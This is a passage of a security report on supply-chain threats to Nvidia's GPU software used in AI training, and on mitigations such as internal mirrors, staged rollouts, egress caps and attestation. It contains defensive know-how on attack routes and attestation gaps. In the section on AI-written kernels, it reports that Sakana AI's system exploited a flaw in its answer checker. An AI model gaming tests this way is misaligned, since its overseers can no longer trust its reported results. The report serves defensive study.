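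An altered GSP firmware file would run where the operating system can't inspect it. It could stop the GPU and probably read its memory, which holds weights and training data. It is harder to judge whether the firmware could change results in a way useful to an attacker, because it does none of the model's arithmetic. GPUs can also read and write the machine's main memory, although a hardware feature called an IOMMU can restrict them to certain areas.

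GSP firmware comes with the driver, so installing a clean driver also replaces any malicious firmware. The malicious version would persist only if it could also write to permanent storage on the graphics card or infect the host.

### How attackers could alter a release

An attacker could steal a package account's password or token, steal a signing key, or alter the build system or source code. The method determines which users the compromised release reaches.

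| What the attacker controls | Nvidia software within reach | Who could receive it | Who would probably escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's PyPI account | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL and other libraries on PyPI | People who install the newest version without checking a recorded hash | Most PyTorch users, whose packages require exact versions |
| The key for a Linux repository | Libraries and the driver, but not altered GSP firmware | Users whose downloads the attacker can also replace | PyPI and conda users |
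| The build system | Whatever it builds, possibly including firmware before Nvidia signs it | Users of every route, including clouds and distributions that repackage Nvidia's files | People who compile NCCL or the kernel module themselves |
| The source code | Whatever Nvidia builds from it | All of the above, plus people who compile it and forks that copy it | People who stay on an older version |

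A criminal group called TeamPCP used several of these methods against other software in 2026. On 24 March, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package with more than 95 million downloads a month, appeared on PyPI. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that these versions stole credentials and tried to spread through clusters. According to PyPI's incident report (2026), such attacks lead to more attacks because the malware collects developers' access tokens, which the attackers then use to alter those developers' own packages.

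Someone with Nvidia's PyPI token could publish a malicious version of NCCL, but could not use the token to change the driver, which most clusters don't get from PyPI. A stolen repository key would make a malicious package look genuine, but the attacker would still need a way to deliver it, such as control of Nvidia's server or a company's internal mirror. The key would therefore be better suited to attacking one chosen company than to attacking everyone.

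An altered build system is more dangerous because Nvidia would sign and distribute the resulting software itself. In May 2026 TeamPCP got into the automated build system of TanStack, a set of web development tools. Within six minutes the attackers had published 84 malicious files across 42 packages, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. By the end of the day the malware had spread to 169 packages on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, and to some on PyPI.

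Malicious changes to source code can spread furthest. According to Akamai, TeamPCP used a stolen token in March to change the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a tool that runs the security scanner Trivy. Projects that requested one of those existing versions received the malicious code. If someone altered NCCL's source, the change could reach people who compile NCCL themselves to avoid Nvidia's binaries. It could also reach AMD's RCCL and Meta's NCCLX if their developers merged it without noticing.

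*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the group also attacked large companies, putting malware into an official Microsoft package for Python developers and reaching internal code at GitHub.

### Who runs Nvidia's software

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 GPUs, so Nvidia's share would be equivalent to at least 12 million.

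These figures measure computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so a faster GPU counts as more than one H100. Most of its estimates for individual chips could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

The leading AI developers differ in how much they depend on Nvidia. This table's estimates of computing power are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

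| Developer | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |

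Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* confirms that OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips. Google is the least exposed. Epoch AI estimates that it holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and that TPUs, which don't run CUDA, make up almost four-fifths of that. Anthropic is in between, because a compromised Nvidia release could reach part of its computing power but not its TPUs or Trainium chips.

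Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 30% of the world total, so most of the machines that could receive a compromised Nvidia release belong to or serve somebody else. The developers also don't use all their chips for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and running models for customers. The machines that serve customers also hold the model's weights, so a thief could steal them without reaching a training cluster.

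Download counts are a poor substitute for these estimates. PyPI delivers Nvidia's CUDA libraries millions of times a month, largely because PyTorch's standard Linux package requires them. These counts can overstate a release's reach, because an automated test system may download the same files hundreds of times a day, once for every test, and many of the machines that download them don't have a GPU. They can also understate it, because a company may download NCCL once, put it in a container image and run the image on 10,000 GPUs. LiteLLM has 95 million downloads a month, or about 130,000 an hour, but nobody could infer from this how many companies ran a malicious version.

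The reach of a compromised release also depends on who owns the machines. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. On a rented machine, the cloud company often chooses the driver and the customer chooses the libraries. A compromised driver could therefore reach many developers through one cloud company's decision, while a compromised cuDNN would reach only the developers who chose to use it.

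### Nvidia's ownership of Slurm

Some of Nvidia's software also runs on clusters without Nvidia GPUs, such as Slurm, the job scheduler it acquired when it bought SchedMD. SchedMD's several hundred customers include government agencies and banks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). Nvidia said when it announced the purchase that more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers use Slurm. Guo and Tomlinson found that Slurm is widely used in AI clusters built like supercomputers, though Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, is becoming more common elsewhere.

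An altered Slurm could do a great deal of damage because it runs a service on every machine in the cluster, normally with the full administrator rights required to start jobs under many users' accounts. Two accidental flaws were published in November 2026. According to stack.watch, one was a memory error in a Slurm process that runs with those rights, and the other could leak authentication keys. A malicious release would already have those rights without exploiting either flaw.

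Slurm had the same privileges before Nvidia bought SchedMD, so this danger isn't new, but the purchase may have concentrated it. If Nvidia moves Slurm onto the build systems it uses for its GPU software, one intruder could reach both.

The public debate has been about competition instead. Some specialists fear that Nvidia will favour its own hardware in future versions of Slurm, according to the OECD's *Nvidia's Acquisition of SchedMD Raises Concerns Over Fair Access* (2026). Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. Hamza Mian, a supercomputing expert quoted by The Stack, expects that some large users are ready to fork it if necessary.

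### How slowly a bad release would spread

A new Nvidia release doesn't reach every cluster at once, because many operators wait until a training run ends. Suppose that each week a fraction r of the clusters still on an older version install the new one. After t weeks, the share that has it is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

If r is 5%, the share after eight weeks is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The 5% is an assumption, since there is no reliable public figure for how quickly clusters update. The result depends heavily on it:

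| Clusters that update each week | After 1 week | After 8 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of those remaining | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| 5% of those remaining | 5% | 34% | 74% |
| 20% of those remaining | 20% | 83% | Almost 100% |

Early detection therefore helps a great deal. If 5% of clusters update each week, a bad release caught within a day would have reached fewer than one cluster in 100. But slow updating also delays removal. If operators replaced the bad version at the same 5% a week, about 66% of the affected clusters would still have it eight weeks after the fix, though a public warning would presumably make operators update faster.

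The formula treats clusters as equal and independent, which they aren't. One large cloud company could move a tenth of the world's GPUs to a new driver in a week. New clusters are likely to start with a recent version. Developers who rebuild their containers every night may pick up a new library within hours if they haven't pinned its version.

Automatic updates can remove the delay. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for software that runs inside the Windows kernel. The fault was accidental, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million machines. Nvidia doesn't push drivers to Linux clusters automatically, so operators have time to hear about a problem if somebody else finds it first.

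### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In two well-known cases, attackers got malicious code into official releases. One involved SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into SolarWinds' build system and installed a program that replaced one source file with a malicious version whenever the company compiled Orion. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers.

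XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a maintainer, then hid a backdoor in two releases. On some systems it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the usual program for remote logins. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the project's public source history, so people who read only the history would have missed that part.

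| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| From first bad release to discovery | About nine months, from March to December 2020 | About five weeks, from 24 February to 29 March 2024 |
| Who received it | Fewer than 18,000 customers, by the company's estimate | No reliable count; mainly users of test and fast-updating versions of Linux |
| Known victims of further intrusion | About 100 companies and nine US agencies, according to the White House | None |
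| How someone found it | The security company FireEye was investigating a break-in at its own offices | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins took about half a second too long |

The SolarWinds attackers broke further into only about 0.6% of the organisations that had installed the bad version of Orion. They chose whom to pursue and avoided attention by leaving the rest alone. The backdoored release of XZ Utils did little damage because most production systems used older versions, which supports the idea that slow updating limits a bad release. But SolarWinds's customers had nine months to update. If 5% of the remaining clusters installed a new release each week, about 86% would have it in that time.

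The precedents differ from a compromised Nvidia release in several ways. Orion routinely connected to many other machines, so its messages to the attackers blended in. cuBLAS has no reason to contact the internet, so an altered copy that did would stand out on a well-monitored cluster. But an attacker who only wanted to change a model's behaviour wouldn't need the library to send any messages, and neither precedent involved that kind of attack.

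Freund's discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor is also an imperfect guide to how someone might find one in Nvidia's libraries. Engineers time GPU kernels far more carefully than most people time their logins, so they would notice a half-second delay in a matrix multiplication. But once Freund was suspicious, he could compare the release with its public source and disassemble the compiled code. Someone suspicious of cuBLAS has no public source to compare, and Nvidia's licence forbids disassembly. On the other hand, XZ Utils depended on one overworked volunteer who welcomed help, while Nvidia pays teams of engineers to maintain its libraries, so an attacker would more likely steal an employee's account or recruit an insider than volunteer as a maintainer.

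The harm also depends more on who the victims are than on how many there are. The SolarWinds attackers were spying on many governments and companies, so 100 victims out of 18,000 was a meaningful result. Only a handful of developers train the most capable AI models, so an attacker who wanted one of those models could ignore nearly every cluster that installed the bad release and still succeed by reaching the right one.

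## Which Nvidia components can a developer replace?

A developer can replace cuBLAS and cuDNN with open-source GPU kernels, often with little or no loss of speed. NCCL has substitutes, such as Meta's NCCLX. The closed compiler and the user-space driver are much harder to replace, and nobody outside Nvidia can replace the signed firmware.

### Replacing cuBLAS and cuDNN

Developers can write a substitute with tools such as CUTLASS and Triton. CUTLASS gives C++ programmers detailed control over matrix multiplication. With Triton, developers describe the work on a block of data in Python, and the compiler manages the individual threads. For attention, many developers use FlashAttention, a family of open-source GPU kernels that process the text block by block without storing the full matrix of attention scores.

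DeepSeek has replaced more of these components than any other developer has publicly reported. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company replaced cuBLAS "end-to-end" with its own DeepGEMM library so that each token (a piece of text) would give a bit-for-bit identical result whatever else was in the batch. cuBLAS can't guarantee this because its method depends on the size of the matrices. DeepSeek also replaced most of PyTorch's smaller operations with GPU kernels written in TileLang, an open-source language similar to Triton, and used them in large-scale training.

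A developer replacing cuBLAS only has to reproduce the operations their model uses. *KernelGenBench* (2026) splits cuBLAS's matrix multiplication alone into 14 variants by number format, batching and index size, and one model may need only a few of them.

A substitute's speed depends on the chip and on how much work goes into writing it. Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, compared a 53-line Triton program with cuBLAS. The program nearly matched cuBLAS in one test on an H100 but was much slower on a B200. They used Triton versions 3.3 and 3.4, so newer versions may do better.

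Specialists can beat cuBLAS. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, wrote GPU kernels that were faster than the best method in cuBLAS 13.1 on 294 of 300 combinations of chip, number format and matrix shape. They took advantage of the fact that large multiplications often run at the GPU's power limit. The time t then depends on the energy E that the multiplication uses and the power limit P:

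t ≈ E / P

To multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on a B200, cuBLAS used 403.4 millijoules and the new GPU kernel used 381.0. At 1,000 watts, that takes about 0.403 and 0.381 milliseconds, respectively. The new kernel was 5.2% faster despite taking slightly more clock cycles, because it moved less data and the chip could run at a higher clock speed. Liu and colleagues plan to publish their code.

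A substitute can run nearly the same code as the library it replaces. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that CUTLASS ran within 2% of cuBLAS for all but the smallest 64-bit multiplications on a GB200, because cuBLAS was running GPU kernels generated from CUTLASS. Training rarely uses 64-bit numbers, so this result may not apply to the formats it commonly uses.

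Open-source developers and Nvidia keep overtaking each other in the speed of their attention code. The *FlashAttention-4* post reports speeds up to 1.3 times those of cuDNN 9.13. Its developers then helped Nvidia add some of their techniques to cuDNN, and version 9.19.1.2 is about as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) has since described a faster version written in TLX, an extension of Triton.

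| Operation | Number format | Chip | Substitute | Speed compared with Nvidia's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 60 shapes | 8-bit | B200 | Joule | 4.9% faster on average |
| Matrix multiplication, 60 shapes | 8-bit | H100 NVL | Joule | 6.6% faster on average |
| Matrix multiplication, 60 shapes | bfloat16 | B200 | Joule | 0.6% to 11.4% faster |
| Matrix multiplication, 8,192 × 8,192 | bfloat16 | B200 | Triton 3.4 | 62% of cuBLAS's speed |
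| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 | bfloat16 | H100 NVL | Triton 3.3 | 98% of cuBLAS's speed |
| Matrix multiplication, 8,192 × 8,192 | bfloat16 | H100 NVL | Triton 3.3 | 76% of cuBLAS's speed |
| Attention, forward pass | bfloat16 | B200 | TLX | About 17% faster than cuDNN |
| Attention, backward pass | bfloat16 | B200 | TLX | About 36% faster than cuDNN |

The TLX figures are partly estimates, and they cover attention in which every position can draw on every other. Language models usually let each position draw only on earlier ones. With that restriction, TLX's forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's.

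TLX also trades some accuracy for speed. Stashuk and colleagues checked both programs against a 32-bit reference, with a tolerance of 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value. Both passed at every length, but the largest overall error in the gradient for Q was 1.5% with TLX and 0.24% with FlashAttention-4. They didn't train a model to see whether this difference matters.

Replacing every call to cuBLAS doesn't necessarily remove cuBLAS from the training process. PyTorch's standard build for Nvidia GPUs loads the library at startup, so malicious CPU code in it could run even if the program never called cuBLAS. A developer worried about a compromised release would also have to build PyTorch so that it doesn't load the library.

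### Following one Triton multiplication

A Triton program that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 might divide the result into blocks of 128 × 128 entries, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 blocks. If it works through the shared dimension 64 numbers at a time, each block takes 64 steps.

| Layer | What it does for this multiplication | Whose code it is |
|---|---|---|
| Triton program | Describes how to compute one block | The developer's |
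| Triton compiler | Divides the block among threads and registers | Open source |
| LLVM | Writes PTX, including the instructions that use the tensor cores | Open source |
| ptxas | Chooses the final registers and instruction order, and writes SASS | Nvidia's, closed |
| User-space driver | Loads the SASS and puts the launch command in a queue for the GPU | Nvidia's, closed |
| Kernel module | Has already set up the queue and the GPU's memory | Nvidia's, open source |
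| GSP firmware | Has already started the GPU and continues to manage it | Nvidia's, closed |

With Triton, the multiplication no longer uses cuBLAS, but it still depends on three closed pieces of Nvidia software. The Triton package includes its own copy of ptxas, Nvidia's assembler, so a developer can run the assembler without installing the CUDA toolkit. GPU kernels written with CUTLASS, FlashAttention-4, DeepGEMM or TileLang depend on the same closed software.

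A substitute would therefore avoid a fault or a malicious change in cuBLAS, but not one in ptxas.

### Replacing the driver and the assembler

A few projects replace these lower layers too. Tinygrad is a small open-source framework for neural networks from Tiny Corp. Its Nvidia runtime doesn't need libcuda, because it sends commands directly to Nvidia's kernel module. It can also bypass the kernel module and control the GPU over PCIe. In that mode tinygrad loads Nvidia's GSP firmware itself, since the GPU won't work without it.

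Tiny Corp has used this approach to run Nvidia GPUs on Apple computers, which Nvidia no longer supports. Its open-source driver, TinyGPU, has Apple's approval, and TechSpot reports that a YouTuber tested it with an RTX 5090. A test with one card does not show that the driver would work for a training cluster.

NVK is an open-source driver in Mesa, a collection of graphics software for Linux. It runs programs written for Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and computation. NVK's compiler, NAK, produces Nvidia machine code without ptxas. According to Mesa's *NVK*, the driver passes the official Vulkan 1.4 tests on Maxwell and later GPUs, but support for a new generation may take up to a year.

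NVK can use tensor cores through Vulkan, but its developers are still finding large improvements, such as a change to one kind of memory instruction that raised its matrix performance by 50%. NVK can't run CUDA programs, and NAK doesn't accept PTX, so neither can directly replace the lower half of the Triton example.

The firmware is also closed here. Collabora's *Introducing NVK* explains that on Turing GPUs the GSP firmware also loads the firmware for the chip's other parts. NVK's developers welcomed this because using the same firmware as Nvidia's driver could solve many unexplained bugs.

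Linux developers are also writing a new kernel driver called Nova. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025 show that it could start the GSP firmware on Ampere and Ada GPUs but did not yet have an interface for computation. *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* lists new code for starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the chips in most large Nvidia clusters.

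| Project | What it replaces | What it runs today | Closed Nvidia code that remains | Large-scale training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinygrad's Nvidia runtime | libcuda and, optionally, the kernel module | tinygrad programs on Ampere, Ada and Blackwell GPUs | GSP firmware, and usually Nvidia's compiler | No public example |
| NVK with NAK | The user-space driver and ptxas, for Vulkan programs | Vulkan graphics and computation on Maxwell and later | GSP firmware on recent GPUs | No public example |
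| Nova | The kernel module | Starts some GPUs, but is still in development | GSP firmware | Not ready |

Tinygrad can also compile with NAK. Together, the two replace ptxas, libcuda and the kernel module, leaving only Nvidia's firmware and the chip. That makes them useful for research even if they are too limited for a large training run. For example, someone who suspected that ptxas was altering a calculation could compile the same operation with NAK and compare the results on the same GPU.

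### Can AI write the replacements?

AI systems have made fast GPU kernels much easier to write. The clearest example comes from Nvidia itself. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent powered by Claude Opus 4.6 a week on a B200 to improve an attention kernel. The agent tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. For attention restricted to earlier positions, the final version was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN 9.19.1 in bfloat16. The agent then adapted the kernel in 30 minutes to a common variant in which several sets of queries share the same keys and values.

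By comparison, cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 each took engineers months to optimise for Blackwell. The agent had an advantage, because it could read FlashAttention-4's source code and Nvidia's hardware documentation. It also wrote only the forward pass, but training needs the backward pass too.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an AI-generated GPU kernel for models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks. In a contest at the 2026 MLSys conference, the kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, an open-source library. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically to write GPU kernels. On a standard benchmark, its kernels ran faster than those from PyTorch's compiler.

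The new code still needs careful checking. In the AVO experiment, a program that gave wrong results scored zero, however fast it was, but this penalises only the errors that the tests detect. Rewarding an agent for speed encourages it to give up as much accuracy as the tests tolerate, and it may also find ways around them. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from an AI system that wrote GPU kernels, then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked its answers.

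A stricter check requires output that matches an existing program's bit for bit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes Triton GPU kernels that imitate the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers. On a GB300 with 16-bit inputs, they matched cuBLAS exactly on 110,753 of 110,813 matrix shapes. For larger multiplications, they ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed.

The other 60 shapes revealed a fault in cuBLAS. In one case, each entry of the result should have been the sum of 8,648 products. cuBLAS divided the work into 135 steps of 64 products, which covers 8,640, and left out the last eight. For matrices containing only ones, it returned 8,640 instead of 8,648. That error is less than 0.1%, small enough to pass a loose tolerance. PyTorch's ordinary multiplication function doesn't use the affected method, and nothing suggests that anyone planted the fault.

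The same project includes a checker that compares the PTX of two GPU kernels and decides whether they must always produce the same bits. In tests on more than 51,000 compiled versions, it never wrongly declared two versions identical. It can miss versions that do agree, and often does with attention. The checker would help a developer whose AI agent keeps rewriting a GPU kernel that someone has already tested. But it doesn't read SASS, so the developer still has to trust ptxas.

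AI has therefore reduced the work of writing a substitute more than the work of testing and maintaining it. A company that trains models with AI-written GPU kernels still has to test every tensor shape and number format it uses, in both the forward and backward passes, and repeat those tests when the hardware changes.

### Moving to another company's chips

The only way to avoid Nvidia's firmware is to use different hardware. AMD, Google and Amazon all offer chips for training, but they publish different parts of their software:

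| | AMD GPUs | Google TPUs | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics code | Open | Open libraries, but the compiler generates much of the code | Open library of ready-made operations |
| Compiler | Open down to machine code | The general part, XLA, is open, and the part for TPUs is closed | AWS announced an open-source compiler for custom operations, and the main compiler isn't on its list of open projects |
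| User-space runtime | Open | Closed | Not on AWS's list of open projects |
| Firmware | Closed | Closed | Closed |

AMD's software is the easiest to inspect. AMD publishes the source code of its mathematics libraries, and its compiler is part of LLVM, so outsiders can follow a matrix multiplication from source code to machine code. AMD also documents its GPUs' instructions, and its kernel driver is part of Linux. An AMD user who found a fault like the one in cuBLAS could correct the library and rebuild it.

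Google publishes the source code of JAX, its framework for neural networks, and of much of the XLA compiler. But it distributes the final stage, which produces code for TPUs and runs it, as a closed library called libtpu. Most outside developers also rent their TPUs from Google, so they depend on one company for the chip, the machine and the closed software.

Amazon has been making more of its software open source. In December 2025, its cloud division, AWS, announced an open-source compiler for NKI, the language developers use to write custom operations for Trainium (AWS, 2025). The compiler was then in private beta. AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* lists the projects that accept outside changes, including the PyTorch extension and the library of ready-made operations.

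A developer who switches from Nvidia to any of these companies still depends on that company's decisions about what its software supports and for how long. AWS, for example, is ending support for an older way of running PyTorch models on Trainium2 and Trainium3, and tells customers to move their training code to the new extension.

Moving away from Nvidia also takes work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port of a model with 284 billion weights to four AMD MI250 accelerators. The port produced about 1,327 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests, but it doesn't support training.

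Triton can reduce the amount of code to rewrite, because it has compilers for several kinds of chip. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that matrix multiplications written in Triton reached more than 80% of the theoretical limit on Meta's own chip and matched code that experts wrote by hand. But they relied on extensions to the language, so a developer couldn't simply move the code over from an Nvidia GPU.

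Some Chinese chip makers, including Moore Threads and Iluvatar, offer libraries that copy the interface of cuBLAS. *KernelGenBench* uses these libraries to run the same tests on different chips. Copying the interface makes it easier to move a program, but the new library can have its own faults.

### What a second platform can check

A developer could keep training on Nvidia GPUs and still benefit from another platform by replaying a sample of the training steps on TPUs or AMD GPUs and checking that the gradients agree.

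Comparing results from an Nvidia GPU with results from a TPU tests more than a substitute for cuBLAS can. Two programs on the same Nvidia GPU may share ptxas, the driver, the firmware and any defect in the chip. A TPU shares none of them, so an altered Nvidia release couldn't change both results.

Repeating one step in 1,000 on an equally fast second platform for comparison adds only about 0.1% to the computation. Keeping a second version of the training code correct takes more work. Anthropic already uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it may have much of this code. DeepSeek has at least tested its method for dividing work among sub-networks on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

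The two versions also need to be independent. If both use the same Triton source, a mistake in it could affect both results in the same way. A mistake in NCCL could likewise affect AMD's RCCL, which takes in code from NCCL. If the results disagree, the developer can recalculate a few entries on a CPU in 64-bit arithmetic to find out which platform is wrong.

Replaying a sample of steps can still miss rare errors, and it can't detect a library that calculates everything correctly while copying the model's weights to someone else.

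## How can a developer limit the damage from a bad release?

A developer can't make every Nvidia release safe, but can decide when a release reaches the cluster, how many machines run it and where those machines may send data. These are the main measures, in the order in which a release meets them:

| Measure | A failure it handles | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror with fixed hashes | Someone swaps a file after the developer has approved it | The approved file was already malicious |
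| NCCL and kernel modules built from reviewed source | Someone altered Nvidia's compiled packages but not the source | Reviewers overlook a harmful edit, or ptxas adds one |
| Tests on a few isolated machines | The release crashes, gets a tested operation wrong or tries to contact an outside server | The code misbehaves only under conditions that the tests don't create |
| Gradual rollout | A fault appears within days on a few machines | A fault needs more time or more machines to appear |
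| Blocked outbound connections | A library tries to send out weights or passwords | A library damages the model without sending anything |
| Retained older versions | The new version turns out to be bad | The older version has the same problem |

### Before the release reaches the cluster

An internal mirror is a company server that holds approved copies of packages. An engineer downloads each release once and records its hash, and every machine then installs that copy. If an attacker later uploads a malicious version to PyPI or moves a container tag, the cluster keeps using the approved copy.

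The developer can also wait before approving a release. A one-week wait would avoid an accident like CrowdStrike's, but not attacks like those on XZ Utils and SolarWinds, which went unnoticed for weeks or months. Waiting also helps only if other companies install the release first and report what goes wrong.

The developer can compile the open components from source instead of using Nvidia's compiled files. Nvidia's driver installer has an option that leaves out the kernel modules, and the administrator can then compile them from the published source, as Nvidia explains. This would defeat an attack like the one on SolarWinds' build system. A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils could still get in unless the developer compiles the same files that the reviewers read.

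The next step is to install the release on a few isolated machines. Engineers can replay saved training steps there and compare the results with those from another implementation. They can also log every file the software opens and every connection it attempts.

Malicious code may not activate until such tests are over. The altered Orion software stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation and avoided networks whose names suggested a test environment. Test machines should therefore look as much like production machines as possible.

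### A 14-day trial on 1% of machines

Suppose a cluster has 2,000 machines with eight GPUs each, and the operator tries a new release on 1% of them (20 machines with 160 GPUs) for 14 days. These machines have to run a separate, smaller training job because all processes in a job need the same NCCL version.

The trial provides 20 × 14 = 280 machine-days of experience. If a fault strikes each machine with probability p per day, the chance of seeing it at least once is

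1 − (1 − p)²⁸⁰

| What the release does | Does the trial reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Crashes on first use | Yes, on 20 machines instead of 2,000 |
| Crashes each machine about once in 100 days | Probably (94%) |
| Crashes each machine about once in 10,000 days | Probably not (3%), though the full cluster would then have a crash every five days or so |
| Starts to alter gradients on day 30 | No, because the trial ended 16 days earlier |
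| Fails only in jobs with more than 1,000 GPUs | No, because the trial has 160 |

A 45-day trial would reach day 30 but would leave known security flaws unfixed on the other machines for 45 days. The operator could instead set the clock forward on some test machines. This would expose code that checks the date, but not code that counts training steps.

Meta's finding that NCCL connections silently failed beyond about 64,000 processes is an accidental precedent for the last row of the table. A second stage on 10% of the machines would include 1,600 GPUs, enough to reveal the fault in the example while the other 90% still ran the old version, but no partial rollout can reveal a fault that occurs only across the whole cluster.

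### Limiting what gets out, and going back

A firewall can block all connections from the cluster except those on a short approved list. Malicious code might still use an approved connection, so the developer can also cap the speed of those connections. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable governments, calls for hardware that enforces such a cap.

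The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 2 TB model with a trillion weights contains 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 185 days, or 46 if the thief first compressed each weight to four bits. A cap on connection speed would not protect a password, which fits in a few bytes.

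To undo a bad release, a developer needs the previous version's installers and container images, a record of which machines ran which version, and checkpoints from before the upgrade. Going back to an older driver also brings back its known flaws, and it may not support the newest GPUs. If an attacker had been altering releases for months, as at SolarWinds, the last several versions might all be bad.

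### What GPU attestation can reveal

Attestation lets a GPU report which firmware and settings it is running. Each measurement in the report is a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how this works on an H100:

1. Each GPU has its own secret key, which the manufacturer burns into the chip. At start-up, the GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key for signing reports.
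2. A checking program, the verifier, requests a report. It includes a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates that link the GPU to Nvidia, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the driver and of the VBIOS (start-up firmware stored on the card), and compares them with the report.

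The result includes the driver and VBIOS versions and whether the measurements match, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. An operator who has approved only one version can therefore identify a machine running a different one, even if Nvidia signed both.

Attestation can't detect harmful content that Nvidia has approved, because Nvidia generates the reference values during its own driver and VBIOS builds. If an attacker altered the GSP firmware inside Nvidia's build system, Nvidia would sign the altered firmware and publish its hash as the reference value. The GPU would report the same hash, so the check would succeed.

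Intel also runs an attestation service, but Intel explains that Nvidia's service still checks the GPU against "golden measurements" that Nvidia holds. Intel's service therefore doesn't provide an independent check of the firmware.

| Situation | Likely attestation result |
|---|---|
| Genuine firmware of a version the operator hasn't approved | Measurements match, but the version number reveals it |
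| Firmware that an attacker altered before Nvidia measured and signed it | Pass |
| Altered kernel module | Pass |
| Altered cuBLAS, cuDNN or NCCL | Pass, because the GPU doesn't measure these libraries |
| Repaired GPU memory with an older driver | Possible false alarm |

The kernel-module row comes from a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, in which a user reported that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a module they had modified. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". To check the module, the operator has to use the CPU's attestation or another check on the machine's software.

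Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change and may falsely report a mismatch.

Attestation also complicates network isolation, because the verifier needs reference values and certificate checks from Nvidia's servers. Nvidia records IP addresses and each GPU's identity when it provides them. A developer can limit this exposure by running the verifier on a separate machine, so that only that machine contacts Nvidia.

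### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data from whoever runs the physical machine by running the customer's programs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the goal as stopping the host from reading or changing anything inside the protected environment. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks from that goal.

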